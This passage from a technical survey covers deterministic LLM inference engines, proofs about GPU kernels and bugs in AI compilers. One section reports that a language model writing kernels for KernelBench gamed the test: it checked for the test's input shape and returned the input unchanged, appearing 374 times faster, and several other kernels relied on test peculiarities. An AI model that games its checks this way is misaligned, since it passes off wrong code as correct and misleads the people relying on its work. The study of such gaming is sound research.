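| SGLang, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | Gemma3-4B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Vosti also matched every pair on five other Llama and Gemma models, for a total of 5,488 out of 5,488.

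The mismatches may not be bugs, because vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, and its stated guarantee covers batching but not chunking or cache reuse. Still, three of the four combinations passed every test on Llama and failed in every category on Gemma, so passing on one model is weak evidence that a combination will pass on another.

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to their causes. Some of Gemma's attention layers use only a window of recent tokens. FA3 uses a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to enforce the window, and the result also changes how it divides the work. A longer request in the same batch can therefore change the rounding for a shorter one. SGLang's Triton code uses different algorithms for prefill and decoding, so their results rarely match exactly.

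### What Vosti guarantees

The definition of determinism in *Vosti* starts with a fixed configuration, W, which includes the model's weights, the number formats and everything about the software and hardware that can affect a value. For a request r, view(r) is the list of outputs the request has received so far. Each entry contains the exact bits of the logits and the chosen token. An engine is deterministic if, for any two runs with the same W, and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (such as the random seed),

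view(r₁) is a prefix of view(r₂), or view(r₂) is a prefix of view(r₁).

One run may produce more tokens than the other, but their tokens must match up to the end of the shorter run. The definition doesn't refer to batches or caches, so it can apply to any engine. It also doesn't require the engine to finish a request, or even start one.

The proof has two parts. For the first part, Qin and colleagues wrote the engine in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. They treated each GPU operation as an unknown function f that takes the data for one request and returns a result, and proved that the engine supplies the right data for each request, however it arranges batches and memory. For the second part, a separate analyser proves from the Triton code that each GPU kernel returns f of a request's data, whatever else is in the batch.

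The two parts meet in a contract for each GPU kernel. For matrix multiplication, each row of the input represents a token. The contract compares a run on any number of rows with a run on a single row:

*If row x of the large input equals the only row of the small input, and the weights are the same, then row x of the large output equals the only row of the small output, bit for bit.*

To prove this, the analyser pairs the operations in the two runs. Suppose each sum has 4,096 products and the GPU kernel adds them in blocks of 64. Both runs start at zero and go through the same 64 blocks in the same order, so the running totals for the row agree after every block. The analyser would reject a kernel that divided the sum among several cores only when the batch was small, because the loops in the two runs would have different lengths.

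Attention is harder, because a token must ignore all later tokens. When the engine processes several tokens together, the GPU kernel may process extra blocks that contain nothing relevant to the earlier tokens. In Vosti's kernel, these blocks leave an earlier token's running results unchanged, and the analyser proves this. In vLLM's Triton code, an irrelevant block can change a running maximum from −∞ to 0, which affects later rounding.

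### The KV-cache invariant

The engine proof relies mainly on an invariant about the cache:

*Every stored key and value that the engine may read equals, bit for bit, what it would compute for that token from the same preceding text with an empty cache.*

Suppose each page of the cache holds two tokens. Request A begins "the cat sat down" and request B begins "the cat ran off". Both use page 7 for "the cat", then A uses page 2 for "sat down" and B uses page 9 for "ran off". The values for "sat" depend on the words before it, so the engine may reuse page 2 only for a prompt that also begins "the cat". The engine finds candidate pages by comparing short numerical codes called hashes. Different texts can share a hash, so the engine also checks the tokens, their position and the preceding page.

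The invariant still applies to the stored pages after both requests finish. If memory runs short, the engine can delete page 2, but it can't delete page 7 while page 9 depends on it. If A's prompt arrives again, the engine reuses page 7 and recomputes "sat down" in a new page, producing the same bits as before. The engine never writes to a shared page, so a new request cannot alter another request's values.

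Verus checks that every step of the engine preserves this invariant, along with others about requests and memory. It also checks that whenever the engine produces an output,

logits = Forward(W, history),

where the history is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and Forward is the calculation for that request alone with an empty cache. Determinism then follows by induction. Two identical requests start with the same history, so they get the same logits. With the same sampler state, they get the same token, so their histories remain the same.

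Cache-management errors are a practical problem. *KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 past bugs of this kind in vLLM and SGLang and reports eight new issues. In one SGLang bug, the engine freed a block that still held a shared prefix. Another request overwrote the block, and later requests with the original prefix read the wrong values. In a vLLM bug, the scheduler moved a request's writing position back into a shared block. Neither bug caused a crash, because the addresses were valid. Both would violate Vosti's invariant, so the proof would fail.

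KVGuard checks existing engines. It records which requests may read or write each block and reports violations while the engine runs. On one 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per token by 3.0% in vLLM and 7.4% in SGLang. It is much easier to adopt than a new engine with a proof, but it can find only errors that occur during a test.

### How large and fast is it?

The table gives the sizes of Vosti's main parts in lines.

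| Part | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine and model execution | 14,043 | 876 | 64,952 |
| GPU kernels | 3,028 | 500 | 0 |
| GPU kernel analyser | 17,182 | 0 | 0 |

The engine has about 4.6 lines of proof per line of code, fewer than seL4's 19, but about 74 lines of proof per line of specification, more than seL4's 34. Even the second comparison is rough, because only 168 lines of the engine's specification define determinism, while the other 708 contain assumptions about GPU kernels and other operations outside the engine. The GPU kernels need no handwritten proof because the analyser checks them automatically, but the analyser is larger than the engine and nobody has proved it correct.

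Verus checks the engine in 52.9 seconds on a 64-core machine, and the analyser takes about 17 seconds for each configuration of the GPU kernels. Developers could therefore rerun both after every change, though they would still have to repair any proof that broke.

Vosti decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but is slower than both vLLM and SGLang at prefill. In a simulation of four long sessions, similar to the work of a coding agent, it finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as those vLLM modes. It was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and both engines' default modes.

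### What is still trusted

Vosti's trusted base includes the graphics processor and the Triton compiler, which could reorder operations that the analyser had checked in the source code. It also includes the translation of each contract from the analyser's form into Verus. The impossible assumption in CakeML's theorem was at a similar boundary, and it was discovered only when Lööw and colleagues proved both sides in one formal system. No tool checks Vosti's translation in this way.

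The attention proof also assumes that the values loaded from the cache are finite, and the engine doesn't check this while it runs. A token that the model should ignore has a weight of zero, so it should add nothing to the result. But in floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity is an error value called NaN, which would make the whole sum NaN.

The guarantee applies to only one configuration at a time. A new compiler version, number format or type of GPU changes W, which may change the logits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs produced identical bits when the hardware model, software versions, number format, GPU kernels and division of work among processors were all held fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can alter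 a model's answers and its accuracy.

Vosti runs on a single graphics processor, whereas Xin and colleagues used four to serve a 70-billion-parameter model. A proof covering several processors would also have to fix the order in which they combine their results. Vosti also doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks. Some designs limit how many tokens a subnetwork can accept, so a token's route can depend on other users' tokens. Even exact arithmetic could therefore give different answers in different batches.

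### Determinism without a full proof

Other projects in 2026 tried to reduce the slowdown caused by determinism. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) introduced SGLang's deterministic mode and reported an average slowdown of 34.35%. The slowdown can be much larger. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to use slower GPU kernels.

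LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size before releasing them. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. The method requires GPU kernels whose order of additions depends only on the size of the input, and most kernels meet this requirement. *CoRun* (2026) uses the same property but pads batches to fixed sizes, so it usually doesn't need special GPU kernels.

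Xin and colleagues observed that many fast GPU kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the batch affects which kernels the engine selects. Their system, Detent, represents the selection as a graph and finds the fewest values it must fix to stop the batch from affecting it. On four processors, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the default modes, compared with 1.59 to 6.34 times for SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times for vLLM's.

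Detent guarantees only that the selection doesn't depend on the batch, and its users must supply batch-invariant GPU kernels. Vosti's analyser proves that kind of property, but it accepts only a restricted form of Triton, and some of Detent's GPU kernels are written in CUDA instead.

### What would a proof of correctness need?

Qin and colleagues note that an engine that returned zero for every logit would be deterministic. Their contracts would not exclude such an engine, because they require only that two runs of a GPU kernel agree.

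A specification of functional correctness would have to say which logits are right. One possibility is to require them to be close to those of the exact-arithmetic model N:

|Forward(W, history) − N(W, history)| ≤ δ for every logit.

Determinism makes this easier to prove. Since Vosti's logits always equal Forward, the error bound would only have to cover the calculation for a single request with an empty cache, not every possible batch and cache state. But someone would still have to define what each GPU kernel should compute and how much error it may add, then prove a useful limit on the total error. Murray's method could not certify any image in float16, even for small classifiers, and Vosti's tests used bfloat16, which is less precise.

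One could also specify every rounding, so that only one pattern of bits is correct. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in Lean and could serve as a starting point. The same network can run with bit-level 32-bit arithmetic or appear in theorems with explicit bounds on rounding error. A bit-exact specification would avoid loose error bounds, but it would also fix the order of the additions, so a faster GPU kernel that added in a different order would violate it.

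In either case, the specification would have to cover more than arithmetic. The engine must load the right weights into the right places, convert text to tokens correctly and sample according to the user's settings. A guarantee that every accepted request eventually receives an answer would need a separate proof.

A verifier can also check individual answers instead of the engine. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) compares an engine's tokens with those of a trusted reference implementation that uses the same random seed. Within 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had reduced the weights to 4 bits. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) produces cryptographic evidence that an output agrees with a reference calculation, for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its reference uses fixed rounding rules, so the evidence doesn't show that an ordinary floating-point engine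 performed the calculation. Both methods depend on the reference being correct.

The closest work to a proof of functional correctness compares two implementations of the same model. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Emerge that extracts the sequence of operations from vLLM and from Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model implementations. Emerge runs both on the same input, looks for matching intermediate results and tries to find a general rule that explains each match. For example, one implementation may store a weight matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. Emerge then uses the rules it accepts to match later parts of the model.

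Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new ones. In one of the new bugs, vLLM left out a scaling step that the first version of Qwen needs for long prompts. A deterministic engine could make this error every time. In another, both libraries ignored a GPT-2 setting when they used certain attention code, so even the reference implementation was wrong. Two of the three missed bugs were in branches that the test inputs did not reach, and the third involved loading the weights.

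Zhan and colleagues report that Emerge found full equivalence for correct pairs of implementations from five model families, taking about six minutes for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters. The equivalence is only partly proved. An SMT solver proves the rules for simple arithmetic and for rearranging data, but for matrix multiplication and for attention code that combines several steps in one GPU kernel, Emerge accepts a rule if its two sides agree on random inputs.

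## Can GPU kernels be proved correct?

Developers usually check GPU kernels by running them on random inputs, and AI models now write more and more of these kernels. Since 2025, several research groups have built tools that replace such tests with proofs. Proofs that ignore rounding can cover kernels as complex as attention, but proofs about the actual 32-bit results have so far covered only simpler operations.

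### Threads, barriers and races

A GPU kernel runs as thousands of threads. Nvidia's hardware groups threads into warps of 32 and warps into blocks. The threads in a block exchange data through shared memory, which is small and fast, and coordinate at barriers. No thread can pass a barrier until every thread the barrier covers has reached it.

Softmax, a function used in attention, shows why barriers matter. It turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For four inputs,

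yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₀) + exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + exp(x₃)).

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) describes a softmax kernel with four threads. Each thread calculates one exponential and writes it to shared memory. After a barrier, each thread adds up all four exponentials and divides its own by the total. Without the barrier, thread 0 could read thread 1's memory location before thread 1 had written its exponential there.

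A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The result can then depend on timing, and a test may never produce the timing that gives a wrong result.

### What tests miss

*KernelBench* (2025) introduced 250 problems in which a language model receives a program written in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, and tries to write a faster GPU version. Models at the time beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the problems on average. A submission counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on random inputs, which usually lie between 0 and 1.

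*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models exploited this test. Asked for a ReLU, GPT-5.5 wrote code that checks whether its input has the shape used in the test. If so, it returns the input unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers but not for negative ones. For any other shape, it runs a real ReLU, so testing it on other shapes would not have exposed the trick. The code passed and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

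GPT-5.5 also wrote a normalisation step that calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which is an unreliable formula. For the numbers 100 and 102, the mean of the squares is 10,202 and the square of the mean is 10,201, so the variance is 1. A machine that keeps only four significant digits rounds both to 10,200 and gets 0. The error in GPT-5.5's output was below 0.0001 on the standard test inputs but reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

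Zhang, Yu and colleagues repeated each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one of seven models had written a GPU kernel that passed the original test but failed a new one. Two language models reviewed the 453 GPU kernels that passed every test and outperformed PyTorch, and the researchers confirmed that four of these kernels still relied on peculiarities of the test.

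A tool that looks for races by monitoring individual runs can also miss any race that those runs don't trigger. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) describes a sigmoid function written by GPT-4.1 in which several blocks can write the same output when the input's length is not a multiple of four. The function passed repeated unit tests, and Nvidia's race checker did not find the error. The practical danger was small, because blocks can collide in the published code only if each has one or two threads, and they would then write the same value.

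### A missing barrier in a matrix multiplication

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write the proofs and Lean checks them. Its main example is a kernel that multiplies two matrices, A and B. A language model wrote the kernel in about 300 lines of PTX, the low-level language that Nvidia's compiler translates GPU code into.

Each warp calculates one tile of the output. It copies a slab of A and the matching slab of B into shared memory, multiplies them on the tensor cores (circuits for multiplying small matrices) and adds the result to a running total. Each output entry is a sum of 256 products, and each pair of slabs covers 16 of them, so the loop runs 16 times, overwriting the old slabs on each pass.

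The loop needs a barrier at the end of each pass. Without one, a fast thread can start overwriting a slab while a slower thread is still reading it. The faulty program can pass every test, because on a particular GPU the whole warp may finish reading before any thread writes, even though PTX does not guarantee that order.

LARK deals with races first. It divides the run into phases separated by barriers. For each phase, let W(u) be the set of locations that thread u writes and R(u) the set that it reads. Lean has to accept a proof that, for any two different threads u and v,

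W(u) ∩ W(v) = ∅ and W(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

The same condition applies to pairs of warps and pairs of blocks. If the barrier is missing, the reads of one pass and the writes of the next fall in the same phase, and the condition fails. LARK then returns a counterexample with two threads and the location where they collide, which shows where the barrier belongs.

The condition also simplifies the rest of the proof. If no thread touches anything that another thread writes during a phase, every order of execution gives the same result, so the proof can treat the threads as running one after another. Zhang, Nie and colleagues relied on established theory for this last step and did not prove it in Lean.

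### From instructions to a matrix product

A fixed translator turns the PTX into a Lean description that follows the program instruction by instruction. To catch translation errors, a second program converts the description back into PTX, which must match the original byte for byte.

This description contains registers and jumps, but no tiles or sums. An agent therefore rewrites it as a series of segments and loops. In the matrix example, 12 steps of the inner loop become one body that runs four times, and the outer loop becomes 16 passes. Lean then checks a proof that the rewritten version always does the same as the original, so the proof fails if the agent makes a mistake in the rewriting.

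Agents next prove that the segments compute the matrix product. In outline, the argument is an induction on the number of slabs. After s pairs of slabs, the running total for row i and column j should be

Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙBₙⱼ, where n = 16s.

If this is true after s passes, the next pass adds 16 more products, so it is also true after s + 1 passes. After 16 passes, n is 256 and the sum is complete. The final theorem is that, for every input and every starting state that holds that input, the kernel finishes without a fault and its output equals AB in exact arithmetic.

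Fixed definitions generate this theorem from the task's list of inputs, outputs and sizes. This prevents an agent from proving something weaker without anyone noticing, as happened for a time with xv6's crash safety. But an agent writes the Lean version of the PyTorch reference, which the researchers test on random inputs but have not proved correct. That version is therefore part of the trusted base, as is the Lean model of the GPU's instructions.

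### What LARK has verified

Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested LARK on KernelCraft, a benchmark of GPU programming tasks. With the model GLM 5.3, it verified 10 of 12 single operations in PTX, 10 in AMD's language HIP, and nine in Nvidia's CUDA. It also verified one of five fused operations, which combine several steps in one GPU kernel and include two forms of attention. With Claude Opus 5.5, it verified all five. Every failed proof ran out of attempts or budget, and none revealed an incorrect GPU kernel.

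Each theorem covers fixed dimensions, and these were small. The FlashAttention example handles a sequence of 128 tokens. At these sizes, the PTX programs were faster than the best vendor library on 11 of the 14 operations where one was available.

The researchers also made 42 faulty versions of verified GPU kernels, each with one change, such as a missing barrier or a wrong loop limit. LARK rejected all 42, ten of them because they violated the condition on races. Lean should never accept a proof of a false theorem, so this mainly tests whether the theorem and the GPU model are precise enough to distinguish correct programs from faulty ones. The 42 rejections come from the final runs, after the researchers had corrected some of the theorem's premises and how it reads the output.

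The most practical test used ten GPU kernels from vLLM, SGLang and three other open-source projects. LARK verified nine. The tenth was a softmax from llm.c, a project for training language models. In its last step, a thread can read an output location while another thread is writing to it. The first thread then discards the value, so the race is harmless and comparing outputs would never reveal it. LARK's condition makes no exception for harmless races. After a one-line change removed the unnecessary read, LARK verified the kernel.

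The nine successes are limited evidence about production code, because the researchers had to rewrite all ten programs to suit the translator and changed what nine of them do in some respect. The exception, a GPU kernel from SGLang, passed. Some changes were slight, such as reading a 64-bit index as 32 bits, which makes no difference at the tested sizes. Others removed a substantial part of the computation. For example, vLLM's AWQ matrix multiplication decodes 4-bit weights, but the verified version takes 16-bit weights and has no decoding step.

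LARK also rejects the bfloat16 format and the asynchronous instructions that recent Nvidia chips use to move data while calculating. The GPU in its model has unlimited memory, so the theorem does not rule out writing past the end of a buffer. Integers in the model are also unbounded, the same simplification that could hide the overflow in binary search.

### Comparing two GPU kernels

Volta, the tool built by Driscoll and colleagues, compares an optimised GPU kernel with a simpler reference kernel, without needing AI. It runs both kernels with symbols in place of the input numbers, so that each output becomes a formula, and then checks whether the formulas are equal for all real-number inputs.

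Optimised versions of softmax usually subtract the largest input, M, to stop the exponentials from becoming too large. For two inputs a and b, Volta would have to show that

exp(a − M) / (exp(a − M) + exp(b − M)) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

Multiplying out the fractions gives exp(2a − M) + exp(a + b − M) on both sides, so the two sides are equal. Driscoll and colleagues prove that comparing terms like this determines whether two formulas are equal for a large class of formulas. If a sum of polynomials, each multiplied by a different exponential, is zero for all inputs, then every polynomial in it must be zero.

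Volta runs the threads in one order, looking for races and deadlocks. If it finds none, every other order gives the same result, by a theorem the researchers checked in the proof assistant Agda.

Volta completed every comparison in less than three minutes, including those involving several versions of FlashAttention, which calculates attention in blocks to reduce memory traffic. It also found races in three of the seven programs in a widely cited Nvidia tutorial. Those three programs relied on the threads of a warp staying in step, which Nvidia later stopped guaranteeing. While verifying an AI-written convolution, the researchers found that reading past the end of an array in shared memory can go unnoticed. Their example ran without errors on three generations of Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's checking tool can miss such reads, but Volta reports them.

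Volta's speed depends on strong assumptions. All sizes must be fixed, and the program's branches and memory addresses can't depend on the data. This excludes the step in a mixture-of-experts model that selects the highest-scoring subnetworks. Volta also compares only the first block of each program and assumes the others behave the same way. A GPU kernel that mishandled only the last few columns of a matrix could therefore pass. Users also have to trust the reference program and Volta's own code for comparing formulas.

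### Proving safety separately

ProofWright focuses on memory and thread safety. Its AI agents annotate CUDA code so that VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, can check it. Like the xv6 proof, VerCors tracks ownership of memory locations, but it lets threads share ownership. A thread needs full ownership of a location to write to it, but any fraction is enough to read it.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved memory safety and freedom from races for 74% of the single-operation problems in KernelBench, taking about three minutes per GPU kernel on average. They proved the output correct for only 14%, all of them element-wise operations, in which each output depends on the inputs at a single position.

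Browne, Lee and Salvi point out in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) that ProofWright relies on a language model to translate the GPU kernel into Rocq. A mistranslation could produce a valid proof about a different program. They use a fixed translator instead, and their proofs are about 32-bit floating-point values rather than real numbers.

The system uses Lean to check that a sequential version of the GPU kernel gives the same output as the PyTorch program, and VerCors to check that the parallel version is safe. No theorem connects the two results, so the translation from parallel to sequential code belongs in the trusted base. The SMT solver that proves many of the steps must also be trusted.

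Browne and colleagues tried 30 KernelBench problems, giving each model up to five attempts per problem. With Claude Opus 5, they proved correctness of the output on all 30, safety on 23 and both on 22. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 18, 23 and 11. A safety proof can fail even when the program is safe. In one matrix multiplication, VerCors didn't accept the safe code until the model stated the sizes of the arrays.

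The floating-point check caught errors that a proof about real numbers would miss. One version of ReLU returned zero if y was less than zero and otherwise returned y. Floating point has a negative zero, which does not count as less than zero, so when y was −0 the program returned −0 where the reference returned +0. The GPT model's softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference's function returns NaN. The check rejected this softmax in all five attempts.

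CUDA's exponential has no exact formal definition, so Browne and colleagues replaced the exponential with an unknown function E in both programs. A sigmoid written as 1/(1 + E(−x)) then matches a reference written the same way, whatever E is. Applying the result to a real run requires assuming that the exponential functions in PyTorch and the GPU kernel return identical values.

| System | What it proves | Arithmetic | Most complex operations with proved output | Main assumptions |
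|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARK | Same output as PyTorch, no races, always finishes | Exact | Attention | Lean models of the GPU and of PyTorch are accurate |
| Volta | Same output as a reference GPU kernel, no races or deadlocks | Exact | Attention | The reference is correct and all blocks behave like the first |
| ProofWright | Memory and thread safety, and sometimes correct output | Exact | Element-wise functions | The AI-written translation is accurate |
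| Browne and colleagues | Same output as PyTorch, and separately memory and thread safety | 32-bit floating point | Softmax, and matrix multiplication with an activation function | The sequential translation is accurate and exponentials agree |

### Exact numbers or floating point?

A program can be proved correct in exact arithmetic and still compute inaccurate results. GPT-5.5's variance formula, for example, is correct for real numbers, so it could still be proved correct this way however large the rounding error became. LARK also treats the GPU's fast, approximate exponential instruction as exact.

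Proofs that require identical floating-point results rule out useful optimisations. FlashAttention rescales its running totals using the rule exp(a) × exp(b) = exp(a + b), which doesn't always hold after rounding. Dividing sums among threads can also change the rounded result. Driscoll and colleagues chose real numbers partly because a strict floating-point checker would probably reject many heavily optimised programs.

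Browne and colleagues verified matrix multiplications against a specification that fixes the order of the additions. This did little harm because they were not trying to produce fast GPU kernels. But better AI provers alone could not extend the method to FlashAttention, because it would require proving that FlashAttention's output matches ordinary attention's bit for bit, which is generally false.

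A more useful theorem would bound the error in a GPU kernel's output, just as a correctness proof for an inference engine could bound the error in the logits. Zhang, Nie and colleagues test the floating-point results but don't prove such a bound. Their proof would still provide half of the argument for one, since it shows that the program would give the exact answer if it didn't round. The other half would bound how much rounding can change the program's output.

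For a single dot product, the standard rounding bound already provides that limit. Attention would be much harder to bound, because errors also pass through exponentials and a division. Driscoll and colleagues warn that worst-case bounds for reordered calculations can be too large to be useful, as Murray found with 16-bit classifiers. Vosti's analyser does not need such bounds because it does not prove anything about accuracy.

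## Can the compilers for AI models be trusted?

Proofs about GPU kernels usually concern Triton, CUDA or PTX code, which other software has to translate before a GPU can run it. Compilers also generate many GPU kernels from model definitions in PyTorch or in JAX, Google's library for numerical programs. None of the widely used AI compilers has a correctness theorem like CompCert's. Many of their known bugs give wrong results without an error message. The existing proofs cover only parts of the compilation process and mostly assume exact arithmetic.

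### From Python to machine code

Suppose a PyTorch model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix, adds a second array b and applies ReLU. In eager mode, PyTorch runs the three operations one at a time. Its compiler, torch.compile, which vLLM also uses, combines and optimises them before running them. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describe the compiler's stages.

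The first stage is graph capture. A component called TorchDynamo steps through the Python program with symbols in place of numbers and records the operations on tensors, which are arrays with any number of axes (a vector has one axis and a matrix has two). It also records guards, which are conditions for reusing the graph, such as x having the same shape as before. If a guard fails on a later run, TorchDynamo compiles the program again. If it reaches Python code that it can't record, such as a branch that depends on a computed value, it compiles the graph up to that point and lets the ordinary Python interpreter run that code.

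TorchInductor then replaces parts of the graph with equivalents that need less computation and fuses neighbouring operations. For example, it could put the addition and the ReLU into one GPU kernel, which avoids writing the intermediate result to memory and reading it back. Tiling divides large arrays into blocks that fit in the processor's fast memory. These steps can change the rounding. A fused kernel may keep an intermediate result in 32 bits where separate kernels would round it to 16 bits, and tiling changes the order of additions.

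For GPUs, TorchInductor generates Triton code, which the Triton compiler translates into PTX. Nvidia's closed-source assembler, ptxas, turns the PTX into SASS, the machine code for one generation of GPUs. As *Warpline* (2026) explains, ptxas selects the instructions, assigns registers and schedules the work. Compilation can also interleave operations from different parts of the source and add synchronisation.

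JAX programs go through XLA, a compiler that also accepts models from PyTorch and TensorFlow. TVM is an open-source alternative from the Apache Software Foundation.

| Tool | Main job | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| TorchDynamo | Captures the graph | Reuses a graph after the program's state has changed |
| TorchInductor | Rewrites and fuses operations, generates Triton or C++ | Uses a less accurate formula than eager mode |
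| XLA | Rewrites graphs and generates code | Applies a rule to matrices that holds only for vectors |
| TVM | Rewrites graphs and generates code | Crashes on an axis of length one |
| Triton compiler | Turns operations on blocks into PTX | Changes the order of additions |
| ptxas | Turns PTX into SASS | Moves a memory access across a barrier |

The errors for TorchDynamo, TorchInductor and TVM come from actual bug reports. The other three are hypothetical.

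### How often are the errors silent?

*Deep Learning Library Testing* (Zhang and Jiang, 2024) summarises the first studies of bugs in AI compilers. In one of these, from 2021, Shen and colleagues examined TVM, Glow and nGraph. Crashes and wrong code were the most common bugs, and the stages that transform the graph had the most bugs. Later samples come from users' bug reports and from fuzzers, which test software on random inputs. *NNSmith* (2022) describes a fuzzer that generates random models. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent one.

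| Sample | Bugs | Silent wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| TVM, Glow and nGraph, Shen's study | 575 | 151 (26%) |
| TVM, ONNX Runtime, TensorRT and PyTorch's exporter, found by NNSmith | 72 | 17 (24%) |
| TorchDynamo, reports from 2024–25 | 123 | 28 (23%) |
| torch.compile, high-priority reports from 2024–25 | 138 | 57 (41%) |
| TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, found by Feng's fuzzer | 25 | 10 (40%) |

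All the other bugs that the two fuzzers found were crashes, as were 88 of the other 95 in TorchDynamo. Among the high-priority reports, about 42% were crashes, 41% were silent errors, and the rest had other symptoms. User reports probably understate the share of silent errors, because a crash is easier to notice than a slightly wrong number. However, the 41% may be high because it comes from bugs that PyTorch's developers had marked as needing extra attention. Li and colleagues cite a silent error in torch.compile that prevented the language model OLMo from training properly.

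To find out where silent errors arise, Li and colleagues went through 2,542 reports about torch.compile from April 2023 to April 2025. They identified 116 confirmed bugs that gave wrong results and had a known cause.

| Where the error arose | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Capturing the graph | 18 |
| Reusing a compiled graph | 5 |
| Transforming operations | 21 |
| Generating code | 23 |
| Changing arrays in place | 25 |
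| Tracking how arrays are laid out in memory | 14 |
| Other, including precision and compiler settings | 10 |

One reuse bug affected a model that should have returned the next number in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it ran. It returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because no guard checked the model's position in the list and the compiler reused an outdated graph. Bugs with in-place changes usually involved two names for the same memory. If y is a view of part of x, changing y must also change x, but the compiler sometimes failed to track this connection.

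A proof that begins with the graph does not rule out errors made in capturing it. In another of the bugs, the surrounding program set PyTorch to replace every addition with a multiplication. For an input of 3, the model should have returned 3 × 3 = 9, but TorchDynamo recorded an addition and the compiled model returned 6. The graph was already wrong, so verifying every later stage would not have prevented the error.

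Yuan and colleagues traced 57 of the 123 bugs in TorchDynamo itself to the step that symbolically executes the Python code. Python lets programmers redefine basic operations such as comparison, and TorchDynamo sometimes used the standard version instead.

### What random testing finds

A fuzzer for AI compilers generates a random model, runs it with and without compilation, and compares the outputs. Feng and colleagues found 25 bugs this way, 24 of them within a month, and developers have fixed or confirmed 19 of the 25. But much of the effort goes into finding the same bugs again. When they ran an older fuzzer, NeuRI, on 10,000 programs in ONNX Runtime, one defect caused 272 of the 276 crashes. Their own fuzzer avoids combinations of operations that match known bugs.

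Li and colleagues ran five fuzzers, including NNSmith and NeuRI, on versions of PyTorch that contained 77 known silent bugs. Together, the fuzzers found 26. They found 17 of the 33 bugs in how the compiler transforms operations and generates code, six of the 22 that involved memory, and none of the 15 in graph capture and reuse. Most fuzzers compile a model and run it once, so they can't expose a missing guard. They also generate many tensor operations but little of the ordinary Python code that TorchDynamo mishandles.

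Both PyTorch studies then used language models to write tests based on the causes of past bugs, and each found 23 new bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 from Li and colleagues and marked 14 of them as high priority. They confirmed 15 of the 23 from Yuan and colleagues.

There is much less evidence about the vendors' compilers. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recounts how CLsmith, a version of Csmith for the GPU language OpenCL, found more than 50 compiler bugs, most in commercial products. But *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) points out that Nvidia's closed-source libraries and compilers prevent the use of some standard techniques, such as rebuilding a library to record which code a test reaches. Li and colleagues attribute two of their 116 bugs to the Triton compiler and none to ptxas. The lack of ptxas bugs may reflect how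 hard ptxas is to examine as much as how reliable it is.

### Proving the rewrite rules

Instead of testing a compiler, developers can prove its rewrite rules correct. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for XLA's algebraic simplifier, which contains 175 rules. The tool could express 121 of these and proved 115 for tensors with any number of axes and any size, including 108 that took less than a second each.

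A rule that replaces one program with another can be correct for vectors but wrong for matrices. For the vector (a, b, c, d), one program keeps the first half, (a, b), and the other keeps every second entry, (a, c). Both then set to zero every entry whose position, counting from 0, is at least 1 on all axes. Both return (a, 0), so the replacement is safe. For a matrix, the last step clears only entries outside the first row and first column. A first row of (a, b, c, d) therefore becomes (a, b) in one program and (a, c) in the other, so the replacement can change the result.

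TensorRight needs to check only a limited number of axes. Suppose the two sides of a rule disagree about some entry of a tensor with many axes. Only a few of those axes can matter to the disagreement. Some decide a condition, such as whether the entry lies in the padding around an array, and others distinguish between two entries that the rule reads. Removing the rest leaves a smaller counterexample. If a rule reads n different entries of one tensor and tests m conditions, it is enough to check tensors with up to

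n(n − 1)/2 + m

axes, or one axis if the formula gives zero. For example, one rule replaces adding p zeros and then q zeros at the start of each axis with adding p + q at once. It reads one entry and tests two conditions, so an SMT solver needs to check only one and two axes.

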